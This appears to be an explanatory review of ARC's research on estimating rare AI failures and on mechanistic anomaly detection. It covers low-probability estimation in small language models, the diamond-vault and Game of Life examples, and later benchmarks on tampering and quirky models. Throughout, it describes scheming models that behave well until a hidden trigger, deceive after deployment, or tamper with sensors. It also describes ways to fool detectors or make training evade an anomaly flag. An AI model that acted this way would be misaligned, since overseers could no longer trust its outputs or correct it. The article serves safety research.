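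The revised plan also removes the need to choose what to explain. A network with a trillion weights would get a single piece of advice, about as large as the network, covering all the structure that training put there. The advice would leave out unimportant details with no structure, which the estimator could work out given enough time. It would cover scheming because scheming is part of what the network learned.

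This answers the objection about selecting what to explain, but it demands much more of the explainer, as the director acknowledges. ARC now has to account for everything a network has learned, which it can't yet do even for a network with 432 weights. The formal condition is also an average over questions, so an estimator could satisfy it and still miss behaviour that appears in one context in a billion, at tolerances where sampling would miss it too. The director partly allows for this, adding that a very specific question may need extra advice of its own.

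Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond to ARC's update. In 2025 he had put the chance of the full plan succeeding at about zero and reported that his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. In 2026 the director put it at about 10% and thought it more likely than not that explaining what a network does is much harder than training the network to do it. The director also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

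## Estimating failures too rare to sample

The most direct use of an explanation is to predict how often a network will fail. This doesn't require judging whether the network's reasons for behaving well are the usual ones. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a catastrophe detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. C could be a group of AI models that investigate each output at length. The goal is to estimate the failure rate, E[C(M(x))], for inputs x drawn from D.

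In ARC's earlier example, the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring each condition with a million runs would take three million in total. The resulting estimate would be rough, because each condition would occur only about once. Observing each condition about 100 times would take 300 million runs and reduce the typical error of the product to about 17%, still with about three billion times fewer runs than sampling outputs.

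Even a slight dependence among the conditions can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three at once. The true rate is then a billion times the estimate, yet each condition is only 0.1% more frequent than it would otherwise be. Measuring the conditions separately would not reveal the dependence, so the case for independence has to come from the structure of M, C and D.

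### Training against a prediction

In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model until it handles them safely. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how this can fail. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and a model may behave well whenever an input resembles a test.

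In ARC's scheme, one process adjusts the input distribution D to raise the estimate of E[C(M(x))], while another adjusts the model M to lower it. The red team only has to describe a way of generating inputs that would occasionally produce a catastrophe, rather than find a catastrophic input. The rate might be one in a trillion, as long as the estimator can distinguish it from zero.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that looks for signs that the year is 2032 and misbehaves only when it finds them convincing. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but they would probably get something wrong, such as the name of the president. With a good estimator, they could fill in such details at random, so that a tiny fraction of the articles would be convincing. The estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and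 a catastrophic branch that runs when all three are active. It could estimate the probability of that event even if no one had seen it happen, and training could lower that probability.

The estimate doesn't have to be precise. ARC expects that a harmless model would almost never cause a large-scale catastrophe by accident, because such actions are complicated. A model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause one will sometimes misjudge whether it is in a test, so its rate of catastrophic actions should be much higher. Because the difference between these rates should be so large, the detector can miss most catastrophes, provided it has some chance of catching each kind. Detectors that the model can reliably fool are a separate problem.

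If the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can lower it directly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* calls this mechanistic training and tries it on a small scale. The researchers trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, estimating the mismatch between them instead of measuring it on sampled inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimates are only known to be accurate for random networks, and the trained network stops being random as it learns.

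### Rare words from small language models

In ARC's first experiment on rare failures, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a language model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) is one particular token, which served as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The models in their paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, are transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

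The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. Each token was independent of the others. For each distribution, the researchers selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured using about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling has roughly an even chance of producing an event of probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance for an event of probability 10⁻⁹.

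Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution and t the target token,

Pr_p[M(x) = t] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(M(x) = t)],

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs t only when three positions hold particular tokens, each with probability 1/1,000. The true probability is 10⁻⁹. If q raises each of those probabilities to 1/2, one sample in eight triggers the event, and each success counts as 8 × 10⁻⁹. The average is still 10⁻⁹, but 800 samples are now enough to estimate it to within about 10%.

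The difficulty is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton's simpler method uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the target's score, then makes the tokens that raise that score more likely. It adjusts each position independently, so it can miss a case where the target appears only if the last two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. Its way of proposing replacements comes from an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safety training.

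Both methods need to find inputs that produce the target, but *activation extrapolation* needs only ordinary inputs. It runs the model on them, fits a distribution to the resulting activations or scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a single direction chosen for the target token. It treats the parts as independent and pairs the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations. Sorting avoids checking them one by one. The estimate is the fraction of combinations that produce the target. It can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still be dependent, like X and Z in the earlier example where Z = XY. A cruder version fits a normal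 distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored the results with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve of the form axᶜ + b.

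Both versions of importance sampling, which searches for bad inputs, beat quadratic logit decomposition. That method beat the normal fit, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The simpler importance sampling method did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still, but the researchers had not implemented any.

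ARC still expects searching to fail in some cases. For example, if a model computes SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but the earlier estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ doesn't require one. Quadratic logit decomposition is a weak test of ARC's approach, though, because it uses only the activations just before the output. Hilton hopes later methods will make much more use of the intermediate layers.

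### Tail estimates for random networks

Cumulant propagation, the random-MLP method, uses every layer, and some of its best results are on rare events. To create rare events, the researchers took networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3.

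Cumulant propagation up to the third order took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million, its typical error is about ten times the true probability. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% there, and sampling would need about six million runs to match it. Cumulant propagation beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

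This shows that a mechanistic method can estimate probabilities far too small to estimate by plain sampling, but only in networks without trained structure. Modeling one layer at a time can fail completely when one layer repeats another's computation. ARC's 2024 post gives an example from Thomas Read. One layer computes a bit h(x), a complicated function of the input x, and the next computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two bits agree. The output is always 1, but an estimator that treats h(x) as unrelated to x models the two bits as independent coin tosses and puts the probability of a 1 at 50%.

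Fitting a distribution to each layer's typical activations can also miss features that matter only in catastrophes, because those features may contribute almost nothing to the fit. In 2024, ARC listed as a major open question how to measure fit in a way that gives such features more weight.

### Later work on rare failures

The choice of score affects the ranking of the 2024 methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton fitted their correction curves using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the correction, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu therefore use a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

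They also propose a new estimator, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of 10⁻⁹. The program starts with a population of activations and discards those in which the target token is furthest from being the model's top output. It copies the survivors, changes the copies at random, and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff until the target token is the top output. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each step.

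When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, this method beats all the 2024 methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, quadratic logit decomposition does better because it tends to overestimate. So importance sampling probably won in 2024 partly because of the correction. A developer checking for catastrophes might prefer the method that overestimates, though it would also raise more false alarms.

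The new estimator relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and a poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal inputs. The estimator may also count activations that no text could produce.

Other researchers have moved from single tokens to longer outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. According to Parulekar and Liu, this method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweights the results by importance sampling, which takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues use random walks through whole completions. A 2026 forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer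 rollouts*, measures failures in an interpolated version of the model that fails often, and extrapolates to the original. The post warns that the trend it relies on is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

These three methods depend on producing examples of the failure. They have improved sampling on language models, where ARC has not yet shown that a mechanistic method can match it.

### Choosing the inputs

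Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticized its plan for finding explanations, is also pessimistic about estimating rare failures. One of his objections is that properties of real inputs can be correlated. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². But if a fifth of the unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the probability is 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is five million times higher. The correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so the model's weights may contain no information about it.

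ARC answers that an estimator needs to account for such correlations only if the model has learned them. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but points out that a model usually hasn't learned how often users will provoke it into some odd behaviour. The estimates would then be of little use for predicting everyday failures.

He is more hopeful about using the estimate only as a number to lower during training, and thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be worthwhile. But someone would still have to design a distribution of realistic inputs that includes a trigger nobody has identified. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training might lower it without making the model safer.

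The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested adding noise to the training inputs or having other AI models rewrite them. Enough noise would cover every possible input, but most of those inputs would be gibberish. ARC accepts that these measures won't catch every deceptive model.

Some triggers are beyond any such distribution. In Matolcsi's example, taken from Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a public 2,048-bit challenge number. The model can check the factors easily, but testers can't produce them. Random guesses at a factor would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, and a risk that small would hardly affect training. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept a distribution described only by a condition, such as all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. Such a condition could also cover prompts that contain the correct factors,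 but only if the testers had thought of that trigger.

More broadly, ARC hopes the estimator can understand the inputs as well as the model does, by using everything that went into training the model. Its 2024 post uses the analogy of a model that misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a certain 3-SAT formula. If the formula is random and has k clauses, the earlier estimate of (7/8)ᵏ is a sensible failure rate. If training selected the formula because it is easy to satisfy, that estimate is far too low, but an estimator that followed the training process could account for that selection.

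Matolcsi finds this standard as unclear as the one for explanations. He also doubts that any method could estimate how often a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words, would write at least 100 words and end with a death threat, because this could happen in too many strange ways. Hilton agrees that a practical method would have to handle long outputs and even calls to a Python interpreter, and describes this as "scarily ambitious".

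Matolcsi sees a different problem if a scheming model has its own estimate of when its signal will come. That estimate is in the model's reasoning when it makes its plan, so analysing a whole distribution of inputs seems the wrong way to find it. Someone would have to elicit a belief that the model is hiding.

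## Detecting when a model behaves well for an unusual reason

A catastrophe detector can only label failures it recognises, and some failures look like successes. ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and we want to use its predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. But the predicted images may show a diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has taken it and tampered with the cameras or left a fake.

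A person labelling the images could not tell these cases apart, so ordinary labels can't train the model to report the difference. Yet a model that accurately predicts the results of a clever theft presumably represents the theft somewhere in its calculations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the problem of getting such information out of a model *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes to examine why the model predicts a diamond on camera, and to raise an alarm when the reason is unusual.

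The proposal would not require anyone to describe the tampering in advance. Mark Xu, who worked on it, discussed it with Filan (2023) as a possible way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

A *mechanistic anomaly* is an input on which a model's output looks good for a different reason than the one behind its good outputs on trusted data. The input may look ordinary. For example, the cameras watching a diamond in a vault might be showing a recording on an otherwise normal night. A conventional anomaly detector would miss this because it looks for inputs unlike the ones it has seen. It would flag a parade passing the vault for the first time, even if the diamond was still there for the normal reason.

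Neyman gives the example of a circuit that takes three whole numbers a, b and c, and outputs 1 if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. For 3, 8, 5 it outputs 1 because b is the largest. For 7, 2, 7 it also outputs 1, but only because a and c are equal. If we draw the numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, b is at least as large as the others about a third of the time. In about 1 in 2,000 draws, the circuit outputs 1 only because a equals c.

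An explanation that covers only the case where b is largest therefore accounts for nearly all of the circuit's 1s. Given only that explanation, a good estimator should return 1 for the input 3, 8, 5 and close to 0 for 7, 2, 7. The true output is 1 for both, so the low estimate marks 7, 2, 7 as an anomaly. The input 1, 1000, 1 is not an anomaly, because b is largest there too, even though it looks stranger.

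Neyman's more realistic example is an AI financial assistant that scores well if it makes a profit and passes a check for legal compliance. It makes good trades in trusted scenarios, but in a new one it might launder money and hide that it did so. A sufficiently good scoring system would already use every clue in the assistant's visible behaviour, so any remaining evidence of the laundering may exist only inside the network.

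### From an explanation to an alarm

Christiano and colleagues wrote the procedure down more formally in 2024. Let D be the distribution of trusted inputs and L(x, M(x)) the loss of the model M on an input x, a number that is low when the output looks good. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find a set of arguments Π that explains why the model does well on trusted inputs, meaning that G(E_{x∼D}[L(x, M(x))]; Π) is low.
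2. When the loss on a new input x* is also low, compute G(L(x*, M(x*)); Π), the loss that the same arguments predict for that input.
3. If the predicted loss is low, accept the output. If it is high, flag x* as a mechanistic anomaly.

Without any arguments, the estimator should treat M as a random network and predict a high loss. The arguments in Π lower this estimate by describing structure that training put into M. If the same structure produces the good result on x*, the estimated loss on x* should be low too.

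The estimator must not run the model on x*, because it would then always compute the true, low loss and never flag anything. Anomaly detection therefore depends on the 2022 rule that an estimator need not return 4 for 2 × 2 until it receives an argument that includes the multiplication.

In the vault, the normal explanation might be that the image stays the same from one frame to the next because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but the explanation no longer predicts this, because the arrangement wasn't stable. ARC argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake were a replica with every atom in the right place. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap was a large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

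ARC also considers an easier problem called *safe distillation*, in which a trusted but slow model s defines the right answer. A fast model f gives similar answers on trusted inputs, and the arguments Π explain why. On a new input, the estimator computes

G(s(x*); Π, the record of f's computation on x*).

The method guesses the slow model's answer from the fast model's internal work. If the guess differs from the fast model's answer, the reason the two models usually agree may not apply. What counts as an anomaly is clear here, because anyone willing to wait could run the slow model and compare its answer with the fast model's.

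### Training against the detector and the flag

Developers could count an output as bad if the catastrophe detector responds to it because it looks catastrophic, or if the anomaly flag responds because it looks good for the wrong reason. They could then estimate how often the model produces bad outputs and train it to lower that estimate. ARC lists anomaly detection as an optional part of its 2026 plan, and hopes that developers could train against flags for deception and for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

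Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, explained in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026) why a detector may not be enough. One could ask an estimator for the probability that investigating some incident would reveal something horribly wrong. The estimate should rise sharply when a model begins trying to seize control, unless the attempt would leave nothing for the investigators to notice. To cover that case, the question has to refer to the causes of what the investigators observe.

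After deployment, developers could also treat a flag as an alarm, shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input. ARC acknowledges that this would not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could reliably judge the flagged output.

A flag needs to be more robust when a model is trained against it than when it is used only as an alarm. Gradient descent could reduce the number of flags by removing the bad mechanism, or by changing the mechanism so that it is no longer detected. ARC believes a flag can stay reliable under such training only if it uses a record of the whole training process.

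The 2022 post applies the idea to a model that has a goal of its own and predicts videos accurately in training only because that keeps it in use. After deployment, it gives false predictions to advance its goal. ARC hopes the two behaviours would have different explanations even if both involve the same parts of the network. In training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed. After deployment, the predictions vary with what the model wants people to believe.

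### Finding gliders

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through the procedure in the Game of Life, a world simple enough to calculate. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

In ARC's example, two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The actual rate is 0.01%, a hundred times as high. Scientists who see only the sensor readings suspect that something travels from A to B, and they train a model to generate realistic readings. The trained model fills a grid at random with 10% live cells, applies the rules for 1,000 steps, and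 outputs what the sensors would show.

The simplest heuristic argument assumes that all cells are independent. It predicts that the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% and then to about 0.75%, and that the sensors are unrelated, so it doesn't explain the pattern. A better argument takes gliders into account. The five cells of a glider appear at a given place with probability 0.004%, the way ahead is probably clear, and a glider that passes through A then reaches B 100 steps later. This raises the predicted rate to 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for unrelated sensors but still less than half the true rate, partly because the argument omits gliders that form after the start.

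To test whether the explanation covers a new A–B pattern, a program checks whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. The explanation doesn't cover a case where one glider passed through A and a different one through B. The program can run this check even if nobody has worked out what a glider is, which matters for networks whose explanations no person could read.

A fuller explanation would include the times when the sensors fire 100 steps apart by coincidence, which sometimes happens, and the very occasional times when a small pattern called an acorn may grow outward and trigger both. Asking for an explanation of the correlation, and not just of the patterns, removes the coincidences because they don't contribute to it. The explanation would still include acorns, which do contribute, and any machine built to make the scientists believe there was a glider.

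Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the rest. ARC's approach looks for any part of the full explanation that accounts for at least 99.9% of the correlation but does not cover the new case. If the new case is an acorn, the explanation without acorns still accounts for 99.99% of the correlation, so the program flags the case. If the new case is a glider, leaving out gliders would lose nearly all of the correlation, so the program accepts it.

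### How much the explanation may leave out

The same rule is ARC's answer to a difficulty with the diamond. Even if no camera was tampered with in the trusted data, the model may give tampering some small probability, so a complete explanation of its predictions will include tampering as one of the normal reasons. In the simplest case, N separate reasons produce the good-looking result with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. ARC calls a set S of reasons *plausibly good* if

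∑_{k∈S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N),

where ε is a limit on the total share of bad reasons. The program flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to explain it.

The result depends on ε. For example, suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in 98% of cases, a guard stopped a thief in 1.9%, and the cameras showed a false image in 0.1%.

| ε | No attempted theft | Guard stopped a thief | False image |
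|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.5% | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| 3% | Accept | Flag | Flag |

The limit, ε, has to be higher than the share of tampering but lower than the share of each legitimate reason, and there may be no such value. ARC imagines a model with a billion equally important reasons for expecting objects to stay where they are. Even with ε set at one in a billion, the program could leave out any one of them, so it might flag a case that depended on that reason alone. Two possible remedies are to use a smaller ε, which requires cleaner data, or to have the AI system choose plans that succeed for the usual mixture of reasons. Neither would help if tampering were behind a tenth of the trusted successes.

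The result also depends on how finely we may divide an explanation. Suppose a new glider case has an irrelevant property found in 0.05% of the trusted cases, such as one particular cell being alive and another dead. We could divide the glider argument into one version for cases with this property and another for all other cases, and drop the first. The remaining version would cover 99.95% of the correlation but not the new case. Since every input has some rare property, allowing such divisions would flag every input.

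ARC hopes to use the structure of the arguments to rule out such divisions. If the argument for ordinary cases never uses the assumption that the property is absent, perhaps it should count as covering the new case too. Or the program could start from a single argument that doesn't mention the property and only be allowed to remove parts of it. Both remedies need a formal language in which the parts of an argument are well defined. Neyman raises the same danger for a search that adjusts the arguments themselves, because too much optimization could make every input look anomalous.

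### Harmless novelty

Suppose a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, forms by chance and sends one from A to B. The glider travels in the normal way, but it didn't form at the start, as the explanation requires, so the program flags it. Likewise, if nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever new defence against a thief may look as suspicious as tampering. ARC considers this problem more serious than the occasional false alarm on familiar inputs. For detecting deception, it might be acceptable to flag everything new for people to review. But an AI system limited to familiar methods is much less useful, and the flag would no longer indicate whether the diamond is there.

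As a remedy, ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both respond to the diamond, so its presence is the latest event that causes both readings. The program now looks for an explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement in the trusted data and for each reading separately in the new case, but not for their agreement in the new case. If it finds one, it flags the case.

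Suppose a detector looks for a way to explain both the trusted data and new readings from sensors monitoring a diamond, without explaining why the new readings agree. If a guard has stopped a thief, the detector should find none, because explaining the new readings requires the fact that the guard kept the diamond safe, and explaining the trusted data requires the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree. Together, these facts explain the agreement. If a thief has tampered with both sensors, the explanation can include each act of tampering but leave out the common cause that makes the false readings match. ARC thinks this could work with cumulant propagation, but it isn't clear in general what it means to explain a correlation in a single case.

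The verdict also depends on how much of an object's history counts as part of the "reason". The gliders post considers defining a strawberry as the normal cause of a certain shape, colour and flavour. An exact atomic copy would not count, because its properties occur together for an unusual reason, namely that somebody copied them. ARC first thought this was a defect but came to think it was correct. For example, an AI system asked to move a person across town should not kill the person and build a perfect copy at the destination. But a strawberry picked by a robot should count even if no robot has picked one before. The procedure therefore has to flag some new events in an object's history and ignore others.

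Even when two reasons are clearly different, finding out which one applies may take too much computation. ARC discusses this problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, and a test for prime numbers illustrates it. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves remainder 1. Up to a million, 78,497 numbers pass this test because they are prime, but 245 composite numbers also pass.

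One of the 245 is 561. Computing 2⁵⁶⁰ by starting from 2³⁵ and squaring four times gives the remainders 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1 on division by 561. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could have squares that leave remainder 1, but the square of 67 does too, so 561 is not prime. The final output is the same as for a prime, but the intermediate steps are different. This check identifies 199 of the 245 numbers as composite. For the other 46, the intermediate steps also look like those of a prime, and telling them apart from primes requires a different calculation.

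### Matolcsi's objections

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi doubts that any rule could flag tampering while accepting unusual but honest behaviour. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots into the vault, and the AI guard builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. The guard's response seems at least as far from the trusted cases as doctoring the camera would be. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a thief used a slightly different drill, while colleagues at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He conceded that the disagreement might not mean much, since nobody had a working algorithm.

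ARC's later proposal, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on the fragility of tampering. If we delete half of an honest guard's actions, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will agree that the diamond is gone. If we delete half of the actions in a plan that tampers with two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty stand. A predictor could therefore test many partial versions of a plan and look for contradictory images. Matolcsi finds this clever but raises several problems:

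- A plan with 50 separate actions has about 10¹⁵ partial versions, though he expects that an efficient search could avoid trying them all.
- An AI system could hire people to do the tampering. Removing part of that plan would probably make it fail altogether and would not leave the cameras in disagreement.
- If the thief also attacks the cameras, an honest guard has to defend them. Deleting half of the guard's actions then leaves some cameras undefended, so the honest plan looks like tampering. ARC had no answer to this.
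- It is unclear what heuristic arguments add. They might allow the program to delete parts of an explanation where it would otherwise delete actions, but Matolcsi never understood how. If the explanation includes the fact that gravity is constant, he could not say what the cameras should show once that fact is gone.

He does support experiments that add noise to a model's internal activity to see whether the noise reveals deception, but considers them largely separate from ARC's theory.

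Matolcsi objects that whether a deceptive model acts for its "usual" reason depends on how broadly we describe reasons. A scheming model behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later, and it turns on its developers for the same reason, so under this broad description the betrayal is normal. A description narrow enough to make the betrayal anomalous would make many honest actions anomalous too. The model may also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case the trusted data already contains the bad mechanism. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that is both varied enough and free of such behaviour.

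He also doesn't think safe distillation makes the problem much easier. For example, the trusted model might be an algorithm that plays chess by examining every possible continuation, while the fast model is a neural network that often picks the same moves. He can't imagine matching the network's internal activity to the steps of that search. His objection about models that rely on outside tools applies here too.

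ARC has accepted some of this criticism. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher named false alarms in anomaly detection among the most worrying objections. The researcher saw this application mainly as a proof of concept that ARC could revise, and reported that Christiano still seemed to think the problems could be solved.

Christiano's comments in 2026 suggest a way around part of the objection about deception. He wrote that an estimator would never report that a chess model "is not trying", but its estimate of the model's chance of winning should fall in games where the model isn't trying. Nobody would have to decide which reasons are usual, because the estimate is about a result that people can check. The diamond case remains difficult because the visible result may be false, which is the problem that led ARC to anomaly detection.

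### Experiments with simpler detectors

In 2022 ARC proposed several experiments that could be run without first developing a theory of heuristic arguments. One was to plant a backdoor in a network and detect the inputs that trigger it. Another was to find ordinary behaviour with more than one cause. For example, a character in a story written by a language model may scream because the model represents the character as scared, or as excited. A detector given many examples of screams from fear would have to recognise when a scream came from excitement instead. ARC also suggested a small simulated world in which a robot can either trap a robber or hide the theft of a diamond by pushing rocks of the same colour and weight in front of the cameras and onto the pressure plate.

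Researchers at Redwood Research soon built something close to the diamond problem. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced four text datasets, each with several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements. When all the measurements are positive, a detector has to tell whether the outcome occurred or the measurements were tampered with. The team's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

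The research group EleutherAI has used "quirky" language models, which are trained to answer some questions wrongly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Their anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with a score of 0.95, meaning that it rated a random untruthful case as more anomalous than a random truthful one 95% of the time.

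This score would not be high enough for detecting rare failures. If the ratings of both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with this score could catch half of the anomalies while raising a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs. If one input in a million were anomalous, the detector would raise about 20,000 false alarms for every anomaly it caught.

EleutherAI's larger study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), tested detectors built from many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Each detector learned what a model's internal activity looks like in a training environment, then flagged cases in a test environment where the activity differed substantially. Some detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

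These experiments test whether different behaviours produce different activity inside a network, and often they do. The experiments don't test ARC's procedure, because the detectors contain no explanation of why the model does well. The detectors are closer to a shortcut that Christiano and colleagues mention in their 2024 paper, which fits a probability distribution to a layer's activity and flags activity that is unlikely under it. Such a detector can respond to any unfamiliar input, whatever the reason for the output. With quirky models, it may respond partly to the name in the prompt, which an ordinary search for unusual inputs could also find. A harder test would include honest answers to very unfamiliar questions and dishonest answers to familiar ones.

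### On the back burner

Some researchers outside ARC are still trying to define the problem. *MAD Agenda* aims to state concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. At ARC, Christiano still believes that explanations will make it possible to train models on the causes of what people observe. But he wrote in 2026 that ARC had spent little time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

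In his mid-2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer says he thinks working anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. Many of his colleagues are optimistic that it is possible, but he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The project is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models achieve low loss.

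## Checking an argument without trusting whoever produced it

A formal proof can settle a question even if it comes from an adversary, because a verifier checks every step. Heuristic arguments don't provide certainty, which makes them easier to find, but they may also lack this protection. That matters for AI safety because the argument could come from the model's developer, another AI system, or the model itself.

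### What an estimator can check for itself

The remaining protection depends on the kind of advice. The safest kind only identifies quantities for the estimator to compute. In the version of covariance propagation that Christiano and colleagues described in 2022, the advice lists pairs of variables but not their covariances. An explainer who lists useless pairs wastes computing time but can't introduce a false number.

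A compressed description of the weights is almost as safe. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC sketches an estimator that would need advice only if a network's weights have a shorter description. The advice would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights. The estimator would check that the program does so, then analyse the program in place of the weights. For a network with a million weights in four identical blocks, the advice could be one block of 250,000 weights and an instruction to repeat it three times. Checking this would take about a million comparisons.

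But a match doesn't show that the description is complete. An explainer could also describe these weights as a block of 500,000 repeated once. That description is true and passes the check, but it omits that the two halves of the block are the same, so the estimator would treat the halves as unrelated. No program can find the shortest description of every string. If we allow only descriptions that expand quickly, a long enough search will find the shortest one, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

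Bare assertions give an estimator the least protection against an untrustworthy explainer. In ARC's example, the advice is that only the first 10 of a circuit's 100 input bits matter. If no wire leads from the other 90 to the output, the estimator can confirm this from the wiring. If wires do lead there but their effects always cancel, confirming it could take as long as running the circuit on every input, and the estimator has to accept the claim without checking it.

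| Kind of advice | What the estimator can check | What a dishonest explainer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers to quantities | It computes each value itself | List only quantities that push the estimate one way |
| Compressed description | It rebuilds the weights and compares them | Leave out some of the structure |
| Bare assertion | Little or nothing | Lie |

### True facts chosen to mislead

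Suppose a network multiplies the activities of the two neurons in each of 1,000 pairs and outputs the sum of the products. Each neuron's activity averages zero. The covariance is +0.1 in 500 pairs and −0.1 in the other 500, so the true average output is 0. An explainer who lists only the 500 positive pairs raises the estimate to 50. Checking the argument step by step would reveal no error, because the estimator has computed every listed covariance correctly.

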